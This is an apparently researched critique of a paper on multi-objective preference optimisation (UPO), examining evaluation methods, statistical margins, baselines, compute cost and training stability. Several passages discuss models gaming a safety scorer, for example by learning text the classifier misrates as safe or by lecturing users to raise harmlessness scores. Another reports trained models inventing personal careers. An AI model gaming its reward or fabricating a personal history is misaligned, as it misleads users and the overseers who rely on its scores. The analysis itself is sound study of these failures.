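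Badrinath and colleagues report only the judge's verdict for the random model. Comparing the safety and readability of its text with the real UPO model's would have shown whether the improvement came from the scores or from imitating the dataset. Similar results would have meant it came from imitation.

### Testing with the scorer used in training

Badrinath and colleagues used toxic-bert both to weight responses in training and to count violations afterwards. They argue that this is the most direct way to test whether a method optimised the objective it was given, because another classifier might define safety differently. This is a reasonable way to compare optimisers, because a method that can't improve the score it was trained on has failed even if the scorer is flawed.

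A higher safety score is hard to interpret, because a model can improve its score by becoming safer or by exploiting the classifier's errors. Suppose a score is the sum of a response's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with equal variance. If training then favours high-scoring responses, on average half of the gain in score is real and half is error. If the error has a quarter of the variance of true quality, 80 per cent of the gain is real. Testing with the same classifier would show the full gain in both cases. A second classifier with independent errors would, on average, show only the real part.

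Testing with the same scorer used in training is riskier for on-policy training than for UPO, because an on-policy model can learn to produce new text that the scorer wrongly rates as safe.

Vu and colleagues print responses that show such errors. They used the same public reward models to label training pairs and to score the results. When a user asked how to discredit a political opponent with insults, two of the trained models refused. One wrote only "I can't help with that" and scored 5.75 for harmlessness. The other added that insults and inciting violence are unacceptable and often illegal, and scored 17.75, although neither answer helped the user.

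The helpfulness scorer gave nearly the same score to a true answer and a false one. One model correctly described Silk Road as an online black market launched in 2011 and scored 20.75. Another called it a legal marketplace dating from 2001 and scored 20.25. Vu and colleagues drew each training label at random, choosing the first response with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two responses' scores. If these two answers had formed a training pair, the false one would have won the helpfulness label 38 per cent of the time. The longer of the two refusals would have won the harmlessness label almost every time.

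A model could therefore raise its harmlessness score by lecturing users when it refuses. The GPT-4o comparison is a partial check, and Vu and colleagues acknowledge that automated assessments may not fully reflect human preferences.

### Checking a scorer against people

In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested models on mathematics, human values and programming tutorials. The test is more independent of the training signal for some of these objectives than for others.

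| Objective | Source of training preferences | Measure at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in mathematics | Comparison with the known answer | Comparison with the known answer |
| Engaging explanations in mathematics | A judge model | A judge model calibrated on human ratings |
| Helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness | Ratings in the UltraFeedback dataset | Trained reward models |
| Accuracy and engagement in tutoring | Trained scorers | A trained scorer, applied after a simulated student replies |

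Using the same test for both training and evaluation does little harm in the first row, because checking against a known answer rarely gives the wrong result. The human-values row comes closer to a held-out test, since the training pairs came from ratings already in the dataset rather than from the reward models that scored the results. The results in the other two rows depend on how well the judges' assessments match people's.

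For mathematics, Shen and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human ratings of engagement 75.8 per cent of the time. For tutoring, they tuned GPT-4o's instructions on 80 dialogues that students had rated, and it classified 80 per cent of them correctly. Its accuracy fell to 66 per cent on 80 new dialogues, with a margin of error of about 10 points. They then used the judge to label about 5,000 examples and trained a smaller scorer on them.

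Even random mistakes by a judge make differences between models look smaller. If a judge is right with probability $a$ regardless of the true answer, the measured difference is $2a - 1$ times the real one. At 75.8 per cent accuracy, a real gap of 10 points appears as 5.2 points, and at 66 per cent it appears as 3.2.

Systematic mistakes can instead create a difference where none exists. The results for mathematics suggest that the judge's mistakes weren't purely random. A judge that was right 75.8 per cent of the time on every kind of answer could rate at most 75.8 per cent of a model's answers as engaging, even if all of them were. Shen and colleagues report 88.4 per cent for their best model. The judge may be better at recognising engaging answers than dull ones, or training may have taught the model what the judge likes, since a judge built on the same language model had also selected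 the training pairs. Fresh human ratings of the trained model's answers would distinguish between these explanations, and Shen and colleagues include a human evaluation and a cross-model validation among their robustness checks.

Shen and colleagues also tested how random errors in a scorer affect a model that it guides during generation. At each step the model wrote several possible continuations, and the scorer chose one. This raised accuracy in mathematics from 68.5 to 76.3 per cent. When a random choice replaced the scorer's choice half the time, accuracy was 72.5 per cent. They describe this as retaining 94.9 per cent of performance, but about half the improvement was lost. The test also doesn't show the effect of systematic errors, which push the model in the same direction at every step.

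### What 512 prompts can resolve

If a model wins a share $p$ of $n$ independent comparisons, the 95 per cent margin of error is

$$\pm\, 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 512 prompts and a score near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is ±4.3 points. For the difference between two models, it is about ±6.1 points if their results are independent. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 4,800 prompts per model. Badrinath and colleagues needed about an hour of GPT-4 judging for 512 prompts, so judging 4,800 would take more than nine hours per model, which is still less than the 24 hours it took to train LLaMA-13B.

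A paired analysis would compare the models more precisely using the same prompts. It uses only the prompts where one model beat the chosen response and the other didn't, so prompts that are easy or hard for both models drop out. Badrinath and colleagues report a separate percentage for each model, which isn't enough to reconstruct the pairs.

Pooling the five models narrows the margin of error to about ±1.8 points for each method and ±2.5 for a difference between methods. UPO's overall lead of 2.7 points over DRO-V, the closest multi-objective method, is therefore barely significant. If all five models answered the same prompts, the pooled results aren't fully independent.

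The margins of error for the safety counts are too narrow. The counts come from ten per cent of 512 prompts, or about 51, but Badrinath and colleagues give a margin of ±5.0 points for rates near 50 per cent. That margin requires between 300 and 400 independent observations, so their calculation must treat each category of each answer as a separate observation. But the categories overlap, and an obscene insult can raise several of the probabilities at once. If the probabilities always rose and fell together, the margin would be ±14 points, so the correct margin is somewhere between ±5 and ±14.

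None of these margins includes the variation between training runs. Retraining the same model with a different random seed can change its scores, and the only way to measure by how much is to repeat the training. Vu and colleagues repeated the evaluation with three seeds, but this mainly captures randomness in generating the answers. On HelpSteer, their method gave Qwen3.5-9B an average reward of 69.55 ± 0.14, while choosing pairs at random gave 69.46 ± 0.15. That gap is smaller than the variation between evaluations of the same model.

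## A controlled comparison on data without safety or reading-level labels

Badrinath and colleagues compared ten training methods on each of their five base models. Five of the methods use no auxiliary scores: SFT, DPO, KTO, offline PPO with rewards of +1 and −1, and conditional SFT. Conditional SFT imitates both chosen and rejected responses, each with a marker showing which it is, and the prompt includes the "chosen" marker at test time. For these five methods, the comparison used models that Ethayarajh and colleagues had trained and published. Badrinath and colleagues trained the models for the other five methods, UPO, MODPO, aoPPO, DRO-V and A-LoL, on the same data, with weights of 0.95 for safety and 0.05 for reading level. UPO used KTO as its preference loss.

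The table shows averages over the five base models. The win rate is against the dataset's chosen responses, and the judge's prompt discouraged long answers. The unsafe rate is how often toxic-bert rated an answer worse than the chosen response in one of its six categories, measured on the most unsafe tenth of the prompts.

| Method | Uses the scores | Win rate (%) | Unsafe rate (%) | Readability reward |
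|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | No | 29.4 | 36.2 | 0.49 |
| Conditional SFT | No | 29.8 | 36.6 | 0.47 |
| Offline PPO | No | 31.7 | 36.6 | 0.40 |
| DPO | No | 22.4 | 50.2 | 0.31 |
| KTO | No | 20.2 | 45.7 | 0.27 |
| UPO | Yes | 32.3 | 28.2 | 0.51 |
| DRO-V | Yes | 29.6 | 39.2 | 0.47 |
| aoPPO | Yes | 29.4 | 37.1 | 0.41 |
| MODPO | Yes | 22.1 | 46.8 | 0.32 |
| A-LoL | Yes | 10.9 | 67.7 | 0.39 |

UPO is the only method that beat SFT on all three averages. Its unsafe rate is 8.0 points lower than SFT's. Its win rate is 2.9 points higher, just outside the ±2.5 margin of error, and the 0.02 difference in readability is within the noise. Offline PPO, which did not use safety or reading scores, had a win rate within a point of UPO's.

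All five base models show a safety gain over SFT, both on the most unsafe tenth of the prompts (29.6 per cent on average) and on the most unsafe fifth (35.6 per cent). This consistency is better evidence than the reported margins of error, which are too narrow for these counts.

Some of the other safety figures rest on very few answers. Badrinath and colleagues report that, at the stricter threshold of 0.1, UPO on LLaMA-7B reduced threats by 80 per cent relative to offline PPO and by 75 per cent relative to DPO. The test used the most unsafe fifth of 512 prompts, or about 102. Both figures could come from one threatening answer under UPO, five under offline PPO and four under DPO.

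The paper also emphasises that UPO's win rate is 60 per cent higher than KTO's and its readability reward 89 per cent higher. KTO is a natural comparison because UPO builds on it, but KTO made the SFT model worse on all three measures. It lowered the readability reward from 0.49 to 0.27, while UPO's reward is 0.51, so nearly all of the 89 per cent difference comes from avoiding that drop.

### Why DPO and KTO did worse than SFT

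DPO and KTO worsened both of the unlabelled objectives, safety and reading level. Badrinath and colleagues suggest three reasons for the weak results in their comparison: the Pythia models rambled after some kinds of training, unsafe examples are rare, and many labels mark the less safe or less readable response as better.

Rambling accounts for most of the difference in win rates. On the three Pythia models, the average win rates were about 22 per cent for SFT, 12 for DPO and 7 for KTO. On the two LLaMA models, they were 40, 38 and 40. About five-sixths of UPO's 12-point lead over KTO comes from the Pythia models.

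These differences may also depend on the test. Ethayarajh and colleagues had an earlier version of GPT-4 judge their models on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness, and found no significant difference between methods for models below 13 billion parameters. Badrinath and colleagues measured win rates of 5.9 per cent for DPO and 17.8 per cent for offline PPO on the smallest Pythia model. For DPO on LLaMA-13B, Ethayarajh and colleagues found a win rate of about 50 per cent, compared with 36.1 per cent for Badrinath and colleagues. Since the models were the same, the difference must come from the judge, its prompt, the test questions or the settings for generating answers.

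The labels are a more likely cause of the harder text than rambling by the Pythia models. They slightly favour harder text and may also favour features that tend to come with it, such as longer sentences. Rambling on Pythia doesn't explain why DPO's readability reward was slightly lower on the LLaMA models (0.28 and 0.29) than on the Pythia models (0.31 to 0.34), or why KTO's readability reward on LLaMA was only about half of SFT's when their win rates were the same.

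More surprisingly, DPO raised the unsafe rate from 36.2 to 50.2 per cent. When Li and colleagues trained on HH alone, DPO and PPO made models slightly less toxic than SFT had. The training data here also includes Reddit answers and OpenAssistant dialogues, and the measure is different. Even a trivial excess over the chosen response counts as a violation, and a long answer has more chances to include a phrase that causes one. DPO therefore made the models less safe by this measure, but the 50.2 per cent rate does not mean that half of their answers were offensive.

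### What adding the scores changed

Three of the methods that use scores extend a preference-only method in the table, so subtracting one row from the other shows what the extension changed:

| Comparison | Change in win rate | Change in unsafe rate | Change in readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO to MODPO | −0.3 | −3.4 | +0.01 |
| Offline PPO to aoPPO | −2.3 | +0.5 | +0.01 |
| KTO to UPO | +12.1 | −17.5 | +0.24 |

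MODPO and aoPPO perform almost the same as the methods they extend. MODPO's small safety gain over DPO disappears on the most unsafe fifth of the prompts, where its unsafe rate is 47.9 per cent and DPO's is 46.8. Badrinath and colleagues attribute such failures to rare unsafe examples and contrary labels, which they expect to hurt methods that learn from binary comparisons.

The size of the scores is at least as good an explanation. An ordinary response with a safety score of 0.99 has a combined score between 0.94 and 0.99, depending on how easy it is to read. In aoPPO, reading level can change the total reward by at most 0.05, while the preference label changes it by 2. MODPO's margins are just as small unless the developer scales them up. UPO's exponential weights amplify the safety score enough to matter, but they still barely distinguish easy text from hard text.

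Badrinath and colleagues did not tune the weights of 0.95 and 0.05. Equal weights gave UPO a higher win rate but a worse safety result. Badrinath and colleagues don't report MODPO's results with larger margins, so the comparison can't show whether MODPO fails on contrary labels in general or only when the scores are this small.

UPO also differs from MODPO and aoPPO in that its auxiliary term is a form of supervised fine-tuning, so it adds imitation of the dataset as well as the scores. The 12-point gain in win rate and the recovery in readability could come from either the imitation or the scores.

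### Other versions, tested on LLaMA-13B

Badrinath and colleagues ran several variations on LLaMA-13B, the largest model.

| Method | Win rate (%) | Unsafe rate (%) | Readability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 41.4 | 34.9 | 0.48 |
| DPO | 36.1 | 50.2 | 0.29 |
| MODPO | 38.8 | 46.8 | 0.29 |
| Reward-conditioned DPO | 39.4 | 51.5 | 0.28 |
| UPO based on DPO | 45.1 | 27.0 | 0.43 |
| UPO based on KTO | 44.4 | 23.8 | 0.51 |
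| UPO based on KTO, random scores | 47.4 | Not reported | Not reported |

UPO's auxiliary term improved DPO as well as KTO, so its benefit doesn't depend on the preference loss. With DPO, however, the text was still slightly harder to read than the SFT model's. Badrinath and colleagues suspect that DPO works less well as a base for UPO because each batch contains both responses to the same prompt, which makes the examples less varied.

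Reward-conditioned DPO had almost no effect on safety or readability. The training prompts included the combined score, rounded to two decimal places, and the test prompts specified a score of 1. To write easier text on request, the model would have had to learn that 0.99 in a prompt means fourth-grade prose and 0.94 means ninth-grade prose. A separate score for each objective would have been easier to learn from.

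This version also seems to omit the label-swapped second copy of each pair, which is central to Zhang and colleagues' method. Badrinath and colleagues describe adding the score to the prompt and otherwise following ordinary DPO. Without the swapped copy, training still penalizes a rejected response even when its score exactly matches the one in the prompt. The poor result is therefore weak evidence about the original method.

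Changing UPO's own settings made little difference, and all the results were within the margin of error of those from the default settings. Lowering $\gamma$, the weight on the auxiliary term, from 0.5 to 0.3 gave a win rate of 43.0 per cent, an unsafe rate of 20.1 per cent and a readability reward of 0.46. Doubling $\alpha$, which makes the weights depend more strongly on the scores, gave 43.1 per cent, 23.3 per cent and 0.50.

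### Trade-offs between safety and readability

Badrinath and colleagues trained LLaMA-13B with a range of weights on safety and reading level to see how the methods trade one objective for the other. UPO's Pareto front lay beyond those of aoPPO and DRO-V, both for overall safety and for toxicity, obscenity, identity attacks, threats and sexually explicit material separately.

In the test that added brevity as a third objective, UPO achieved a larger hypervolume than DRO-V, and its advantage was spread across most of its models. All but one of the UPO models were more readable than the most readable DRO-V model. On each of the other two objectives, at least half of the UPO models beat the best DRO-V model. Readability and brevity tended to improve together under UPO.

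The fronts leave out MODPO and the SFT model that training started from. On LLaMA-13B at the default weights, DRO-V was about as readable as the SFT model (0.49 against 0.48) but had a higher unsafe rate (42.1 per cent against 34.9). DRO-V is therefore easier to beat than the SFT model.

Changing the weights had some effect on UPO. The correlation between weight and score was 0.48 for safety and 0.75 for reading level, so the weight accounts for about 23 per cent of the variance in the safety score and 56 per cent in the reading score. Among UPO, aoPPO and DRO-V, only UPO responded to both weights in the intended direction by more than a trivial amount.

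A run with all the auxiliary weight on reading level shows roughly how large the effect can be. The model wrote at an average grade level of 6.98, compared with 7.30 for UPO with the default weights and 7.55 for SFT. Its win rate was 47.1 per cent, so the easier text didn't hurt its results with the judge. Badrinath and colleagues compare the grade level with 9.23 for KTO, but their main results give that figure for LLaMA-7B, and KTO's level on LLaMA-13B was 9.45. Even the maximum weight made the text only about half a grade easier than that of SFT, the model a developer would start with. The homework company wants text for ten-year-olds, and this model still wrote at about a seventh-grade level.

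### Did the scores cause the improvement?

UPO's win rate with the judge was no lower when it trained on random scores, so the gain doesn't require any information about safety or readability.

The random run also changed the amount of imitation. Badrinath and colleagues calculate that its auxiliary term had an average weight of about 1.21. In the run with real scores, the scores are close together for most responses, so most advantages are near zero and the average weight should be near $\gamma$, or 0.5. If so, the random run trained the model to imitate the dataset more than twice as strongly. This could explain why it did slightly better with the judge, although the difference is within the margin of error.

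Imitation alone could plausibly help. According to *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025), losses such as DPO don't determine how likely each response should be, so a trained model can drift away from the patterns its developer expects. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen response's log-ratio falls to −10 and the rejected one's to −30, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the model predicts the label with a probability of 88 per cent, but the chosen response is about 22,000 times less likely than under the reference model. The lost probability goes to other text, which may be long or incoherent. A term that raises the likelihood of real responses counteracts this, whether or not its weights mean anything.

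This argument applies less directly to KTO because it compares each response with a baseline instead of with the other response in the pair. But the rambling answers from the Pythia models trained with KTO look like the same kind of drift, and UPO's answers on those models were about as long as the chosen responses.

The readability result fits the imitation explanation best. UPO's readability reward is almost the same as SFT's, and its default weights favour easy text only slightly. Even without the reading score, the auxiliary term would probably have kept the text close to the SFT model's reading level.

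The evidence that the scores helped is stronger for safety. Imitation without scores gave unsafe rates of 36.2 per cent (SFT) and 36.6 per cent (conditional SFT), and KTO gave 45.7 per cent. UPO gave 28.2 per cent, although a mixture of imitation and KTO might be expected to fall between their separate rates. The weights also give a clearly toxic response less than a hundredth of the influence of a safe one, so the scores did provide a training signal for safety.

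This argument isn't conclusive, because a mixture can do better than both of its parts. On LLaMA-13B, SFT won 41.4 per cent of comparisons and KTO won 41.8, while the random-score mixture of the two won 47.4. The mixture's lead is slightly smaller than its margin of error of about ±6 points, but if it is real, a mixture could also beat both of its parts on safety.

The examples that Badrinath and colleagues print don't settle the question either. Asked how to break a Ferris wheel so that everyone falls off, the UPO model replied "Is this a joke?", while the KTO and DPO models suggested methods. But toxic-bert has no category for dangerous advice, so the safety score did little to favor a refusal. The offline PPO model, trained without any scores, also declined and asked whether the user was planning an act of terrorism. Both models probably learned to respond this way from the dataset.

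Imitation also leads the models to invent biographies, which none of the measures penalise, including the toxicity classifier and the readability formula. When a user asked for career advice, the UPO model described its own career as a mechanical engineer, including a team it claimed to have led. The KTO and DPO models invented careers too. People naturally describe their own careers in Reddit answers, and a model that imitates those answers will learn to tell similar stories.

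A better control would keep UPO's final weights but shuffle them among the responses. The total amount of imitation and the spread of the weights would stay the same, but a response's weight would no longer depend on its safety or reading level. If a model trained this way had a higher unsafe rate than UPO, the difference would be the contribution of the scores, while equal rates would mean the improvement came from imitation. The test would need several training runs and more than 51 unsafe prompts, because the contribution could be only a few percentage points.

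Scoring the random-score model's existing answers with toxic-bert would partly test whether the real scores matter, without further training. An unsafe rate well above 23.8 per cent would suggest that they do, especially since the random-score run had more imitation.

### How fair the comparison was to the other methods

Badrinath and colleagues trained all the multi-objective baselines themselves. They tuned some settings for A-LoL, DRO-V and MODPO, and used Ethayarajh and colleagues' configuration for aoPPO. A team knows its own method best, so a baseline can do poorly because of its settings as much as its design.

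Badrinath and colleagues trained DRO-V with $\beta = 1$, which performed best in their runs and is the value Richemond and colleagues recommend. If DRO-V received the same preference rewards as aoPPO, its total rewards ranged from −1 to 2. The optimal model at $\beta = 1$ then raises the odds of the best response over the worst, relative to the SFT model, by a factor of at most $e^3$, or about 20. Over 200 tokens, that is about 1.5 per cent per token. Even a perfectly trained DRO-V model would therefore stay close to the SFT model, which matches DRO-V's results and explains why changing the weights had so little effect.

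A-LoL's poor result is harder to attribute to the method itself. Baheti and colleagues discard responses with a negative advantage, which makes training close to weighted imitation, and imitation shouldn't produce a win rate of 10.9 per cent when SFT gets 29.4. Badrinath and colleagues don't mention this filter. If they kept the negative-advantage responses, training would keep lowering the probability of those responses, because A-LoL's clip limits the size of the multiplier but doesn't stop the update. This could explain why A-LoL's answers on Pythia-6.9B were typically more than ten times as long as the chosen responses.

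MODPO has done better in other studies. Badrinath and colleagues suggest that Zhou and colleagues got stronger results partly because they used reward models trained on expert annotations of the same dataset. In *AMoPO*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested MODPO on HelpSteer2, which has separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, MODPO won 52.8 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and 63.4 per cent on Arena-Hard, while DPO won 41.5 and 56.4 per cent. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the two methods were within two points of each other on both benchmarks.

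These benchmarks measure overall quality, so they don't show whether MODPO can improve an objective that users ignore. People also usually prefer helpful and correct responses, so the ratings and the preference labels should seldom conflict. The results do show that MODPO can differ clearly from DPO when its scores are informative.

The comparison has no on-policy baseline. Badrinath and colleagues thought on-policy training required too much compute, and argued that comparing it with offline training is unfair unless both get the same compute budget. They argued that DPO does better on an equal budget, citing a test in which REBEL, an on-policy method, won 55.1 per cent of comparisons with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, while DPO won 68.4 per cent with a 6.9-billion-parameter model and similar training compute. But the larger model also takes more compute to run each time someone uses it.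 The test also had no auxiliary objective, so it didn't measure the main advantage of on-policy training here, which is that it can reinforce safe or easy-to-read answers that the dataset doesn't contain.

The base models date from 2023, and rambling may be much less of a problem in current ones. Badrinath and colleagues note that Ethayarajh and colleagues didn't encounter it with Llama 3. If UPO's gain in win rate comes mainly from preventing rambling, the gain should be smaller on models that don't ramble.

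No one appears to have independently replicated the comparison. Liu and colleagues cite UPO under its earlier title, *Hybrid Preference Optimization*, but don't include it among the seven methods they test against their own. They group it with approaches that adjust a specialised model for each objective, although UPO trains a single language model on the combined score.

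## Measured cost and training stability

Badrinath and colleagues recommend UPO partly because training it takes little compute and is stable. Their timings support the first claim, at least in comparison with other offline methods. Their evidence for stability is more limited, and their case against on-policy training depends on text generation being very slow.

### Time and memory

The language model's own forward and backward passes took about 0.03 seconds per training example on Pythia-1.4B, 0.13 on Pythia-6.9B and 0.18 on LLaMA-13B. Badrinath and colleagues measured the time each method added and the average memory it used on each of eight GPUs.

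| Model | Method | Added time per example (seconds) | Memory per GPU (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | UPO | 0.00012 | 20.2 |
| | DRO-V | 0.00015 | 38.5 |
| | aoPPO | 0.019 | 22.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | UPO | 0.00013 | 35.6 |
| | DRO-V | 0.00022 | 36.3 |
| | aoPPO | 0.147 | 30.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | UPO | 0.00015 | 34.1 |
| | DRO-V | 0.00022 | 38.8 |
| | aoPPO | 0.278 | 30.8 |

At 0.18 seconds per example, a 24-hour run on LLaMA-13B covers about 480,000 examples. For that many examples, UPO adds 72 seconds, DRO-V adds less than two minutes, and aoPPO adds 37 hours. UPO's added time barely grows with model size because its value head is small and reuses a pass that the preference loss already requires.

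The figures for aoPPO probably reflect the code more than the method. Badrinath and colleagues attribute the extra time to one additional, smaller forward pass. But a backward pass takes roughly twice the computation of a forward pass, so one more forward pass should add at most a third to the 0.18 seconds. The measured addition is one and a half times as long as all the other passes together.

The memory figures are also hard to attribute to the methods. DRO-V used as much memory on a model with 1.4 billion parameters as on one with 13 billion, which suggests that memory use depends more on settings such as the batch size, or how the software divides a model among GPUs, than on the loss. UPO can in principle save memory by doing without a reference model, but the versions that Badrinath and colleagues tested did not save this memory because they used KTO and DPO, which both need one.

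These timings exclude the scorers. A readability formula or toxic-bert, which has about 110 million parameters, would add little time. A 13-billion-parameter judge model would add more, because it would have to run once on every response in the dataset.

### Sensitivity to settings

Changing $\gamma$, the weight on UPO's auxiliary term, or $\alpha$, which controls how strongly the scores affect that term, made little difference to the results on LLaMA-13B. Badrinath and colleagues report that the loss never diverged in these runs or in those that varied the weights on safety and reading level.

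This test is narrow because neither setting changed by more than a factor of two and the learning rate, often the first thing to destabilise a training run, stayed the same. Insensitivity to $\alpha$ may also mean that most of UPO's improvement comes from imitating the dataset. If the scores drove the improvement, making the weights depend twice as strongly on them should have had some visible effect.

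PPO can be far more sensitive, depending on the task. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) started from a basic version with a batch size of 64 and added three changes. They first normalised the advantages, rescaling them within each batch to a standard mean and spread. They then enlarged the batch, and finally let the reference model slowly follow the trained model instead of staying frozen.

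| Version | Reward on HH (Llama-2-7B) | Introductory coding problems solved (CodeLlama-34B) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| With normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| With a larger batch as well | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% |

On HH, basic PPO achieved nearly all of the improvement. On coding problems, it solved fewer than half as many as the SFT model, but PPO with better settings solved more than the SFT model. A team that tried only basic PPO on code would have concluded that reinforcement learning makes the model worse. The two columns differ in model and kind of reward as well as task, so the table can't show which of these makes PPO fragile.

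### Failed runs and gradient norms

Some of Badrinath and colleagues' training runs with the other offline methods failed. With aoPPO and A-LoL, the loss occasionally exploded or became NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation such as infinity minus infinity). Once a NaN reaches the model's parameters, every later output is invalid, and the developer has to restore a saved copy. The failures were more frequent with A-LoL and often occurred when safety had a larger weight than reading level, as it does in the main comparison. DRO-V also failed in some runs.

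They suspect that unsafe examples are too rare and that importance weights vary too much, which are both plausible explanations. They don't report how many runs they started or how many failed, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. They also spent some effort tuning A-LoL's clipping to make it stable, which UPO doesn't need because it has no importance weights to clip.

The gradient norm is the overall size of the gradient across all parameters. Over the first 100,000 examples, DRO-V's gradient norm averaged 268 on LLaMA-13B and 2,037 on Pythia-6.9B, with peaks of around 100,000. UPO's largest was about 20.

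To find the cause of the large norms, Badrinath and colleagues varied $\beta$, the strength of DRO-V's penalty. The average norm was 257 at $\beta = 1$, 131 at 0.5 and 21 with the penalty removed, so the penalty accounts for most of the norm. They regard this as a warning sign for larger models and for training with low-precision numbers. The norm grew with model size within the Pythia family, but both LLaMA models had much smaller norms than the smallest Pythia. Low precision is not an obvious problem either, because even a norm of 100,000, spread over 13 billion parameters, comes to less than 1 per parameter.

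A large gradient norm is also a poor measure of instability. The largest norm for aoPPO was about 5, a quarter of UPO's, yet aoPPO, unlike UPO, had invalid losses. Removing DRO-V's penalty cut the norm by more than 90 per cent, but that penalty stops the model from drifting indefinitely.

The size of the gradient doesn't determine the size of the step. All the runs clipped gradients at a norm of 10, which shrank a typical DRO-V gradient by a factor of about 27. The optimiser, RMSprop, then divided each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so multiplying every gradient by 100 would change the steps very little. Sudden jumps in gradient size are more dangerous than a consistently high level, and the average gradient size doesn't show them.

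### Deterioration that the loss does not show

A training run can also go wrong while its loss and gradients look normal. DPO and KTO made the Pythia models ramble, but Badrinath and colleagues saw no explosions in the loss or gradient norm during those runs.

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, so training can make both less likely, and it often does. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* attributes this to a penalty that DPO calculates only in part.

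The paper rewrites the DPO loss, averaged over every possible pair of responses, as the sum of two terms. With $h(y)$ for the log-ratio to the reference model, they are

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[s(y)\log \pi(y)\big] \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\Big(B\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\big)\,\Big\|\,B\big(\sigma(\beta h(y_1)-\beta h(y_2))\big)\Big)\Big]$$

Here $s(y)$ is the chance that people prefer $y$ to another response drawn at random, minus one half, and $B(q)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. The first term makes popular responses more likely. The second is a penalty that is zero only when all responses have the same log-ratio.

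This penalty would prevent both labelled responses from becoming less likely if it were calculated over all possible responses, because their probabilities would fall relative to everything else the model could write. In practice, DPO calculates it only for the two responses in each pair, where a shared fall cancels out. The proposed remedy treats all the unlabelled responses as one "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled ones. This needs no new text and almost no extra computation.

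The comparison works because any particular long answer is extremely unlikely, so the hyper response has a probability near 1 under both models. Its log-ratio is therefore near zero, which gives the labelled responses a fixed point of comparison. With $\beta = 0.1$, a chosen response whose log-ratio has fallen to −10 receives a penalty of 0.12 when compared with the hyper response, a comparison that plain DPO does not make.

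Xu and colleagues give an extreme example of where the lost probability can go. A reference model writes each of two responses half the time and never writes a third. The dataset has one pair, in which people prefer the first response to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second response has zero probability, so a model can fit the data perfectly while writing the third response 90 per cent of the time. PPO can't produce this model, because the KL penalty for writing something the reference model never writes is infinite.

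Real language models give every response some probability, so the penalty is never infinite. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO still raised the probability of one response outside the dataset from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept such responses unlikely even though its reward model had also overrated some of them.

### The 26-day estimate

On-policy methods avoid some of these problems by training on the model's own responses, but generating those responses takes time. Badrinath and colleagues needed between 40 minutes and two and a half hours to generate 512 responses with LLaMA-13B on eight A100 GPUs. At the faster speed, a batch of 32 takes 2.5 minutes, so 15,000 batches, or 480,000 responses, would take 26 days. Offline training processes the same number of examples in a day.

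The multiplication is right, but the generation speed is very low. If the average response has 500 tokens, 512 responses in 40 minutes is about 107 tokens per second, or 13 per GPU. A GPU must read all the model's weights from memory to produce a token. LLaMA-13B's weights take about 26 GB at 16-bit precision, and an 80 GB A100 reads about 2,000 GB per second, so one GPU could in theory produce 77 tokens per second while generating a single response.

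Writing several responses at once is much more efficient, because each reading of the weights produces a token for every response. If each of the eight GPUs writes four responses at once, it must read the weights and up to 7 GB of stored results from earlier tokens at each step, which takes about 16 milliseconds. A batch with 500-token responses takes about 8 seconds, and 15,000 batches take 1.4 days. At half this speed, the software would need less than three days. The newer H100 reads its memory about 1.7 times as fast as the A100.

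Adding a day for the training passes brings the total to between two and a half and four days, compared with one day offline. This estimate is calculated from hardware limits, not measured, and it excludes the time needed to score the responses. Longer responses would raise the total roughly in proportion. But the estimate is close to another figure Badrinath and colleagues use, that on-policy training costs a little over three times as much as DPO.

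*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* gives a rule of thumb that sampling is 10 to 100 times slower than training. The 26-day estimate is consistent with that range, since generating a batch took about 26 times as long as training on it. The ratio depends heavily on how many responses the software generates at once, so it isn't a fixed property of on-policy methods.

### Equal compute

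The threefold cost comes from Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, which introduces an on-policy alternative to PPO. For each prompt the current model $\pi_t$ writes two responses, $y$ and $y'$, and a reward model scores them. The update then minimises

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big]\right)^2$$

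so that the change in the two responses' relative probability matches the difference in their rewards. The constant $\eta$ sets the size of the change. REBEL needs neither PPO's value network nor its clipping. On a 2.8-billion-parameter model it ran faster and used less memory than PPO, while DPO was cheaper than both.

Gao and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared 600 of each model's summaries with ones written by people. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model won, averaged over three seeds. The PPO result for the largest model comes from a different team's experiments.

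| Parameters | SFT | DPO | PPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 24.9 | 42.7 | 51.7 | 55.1 |
| 2.8 billion | 28.2 | 53.7 | 67.4 | 70.2 |
| 6.9 billion | 45.2 | 68.4 | 77.6 | 78.1 |

To compare the methods at equal compute, Badrinath and colleagues match DPO on the largest model with REBEL on the smallest, because REBEL takes three to four times as much compute as DPO, and so does training the largest model instead of the smallest. DPO leads this comparison by 13 points, but most of that lead comes from the larger model. The SFT models of these two sizes are already 20 points apart, so REBEL on the smaller model narrowed the gap.

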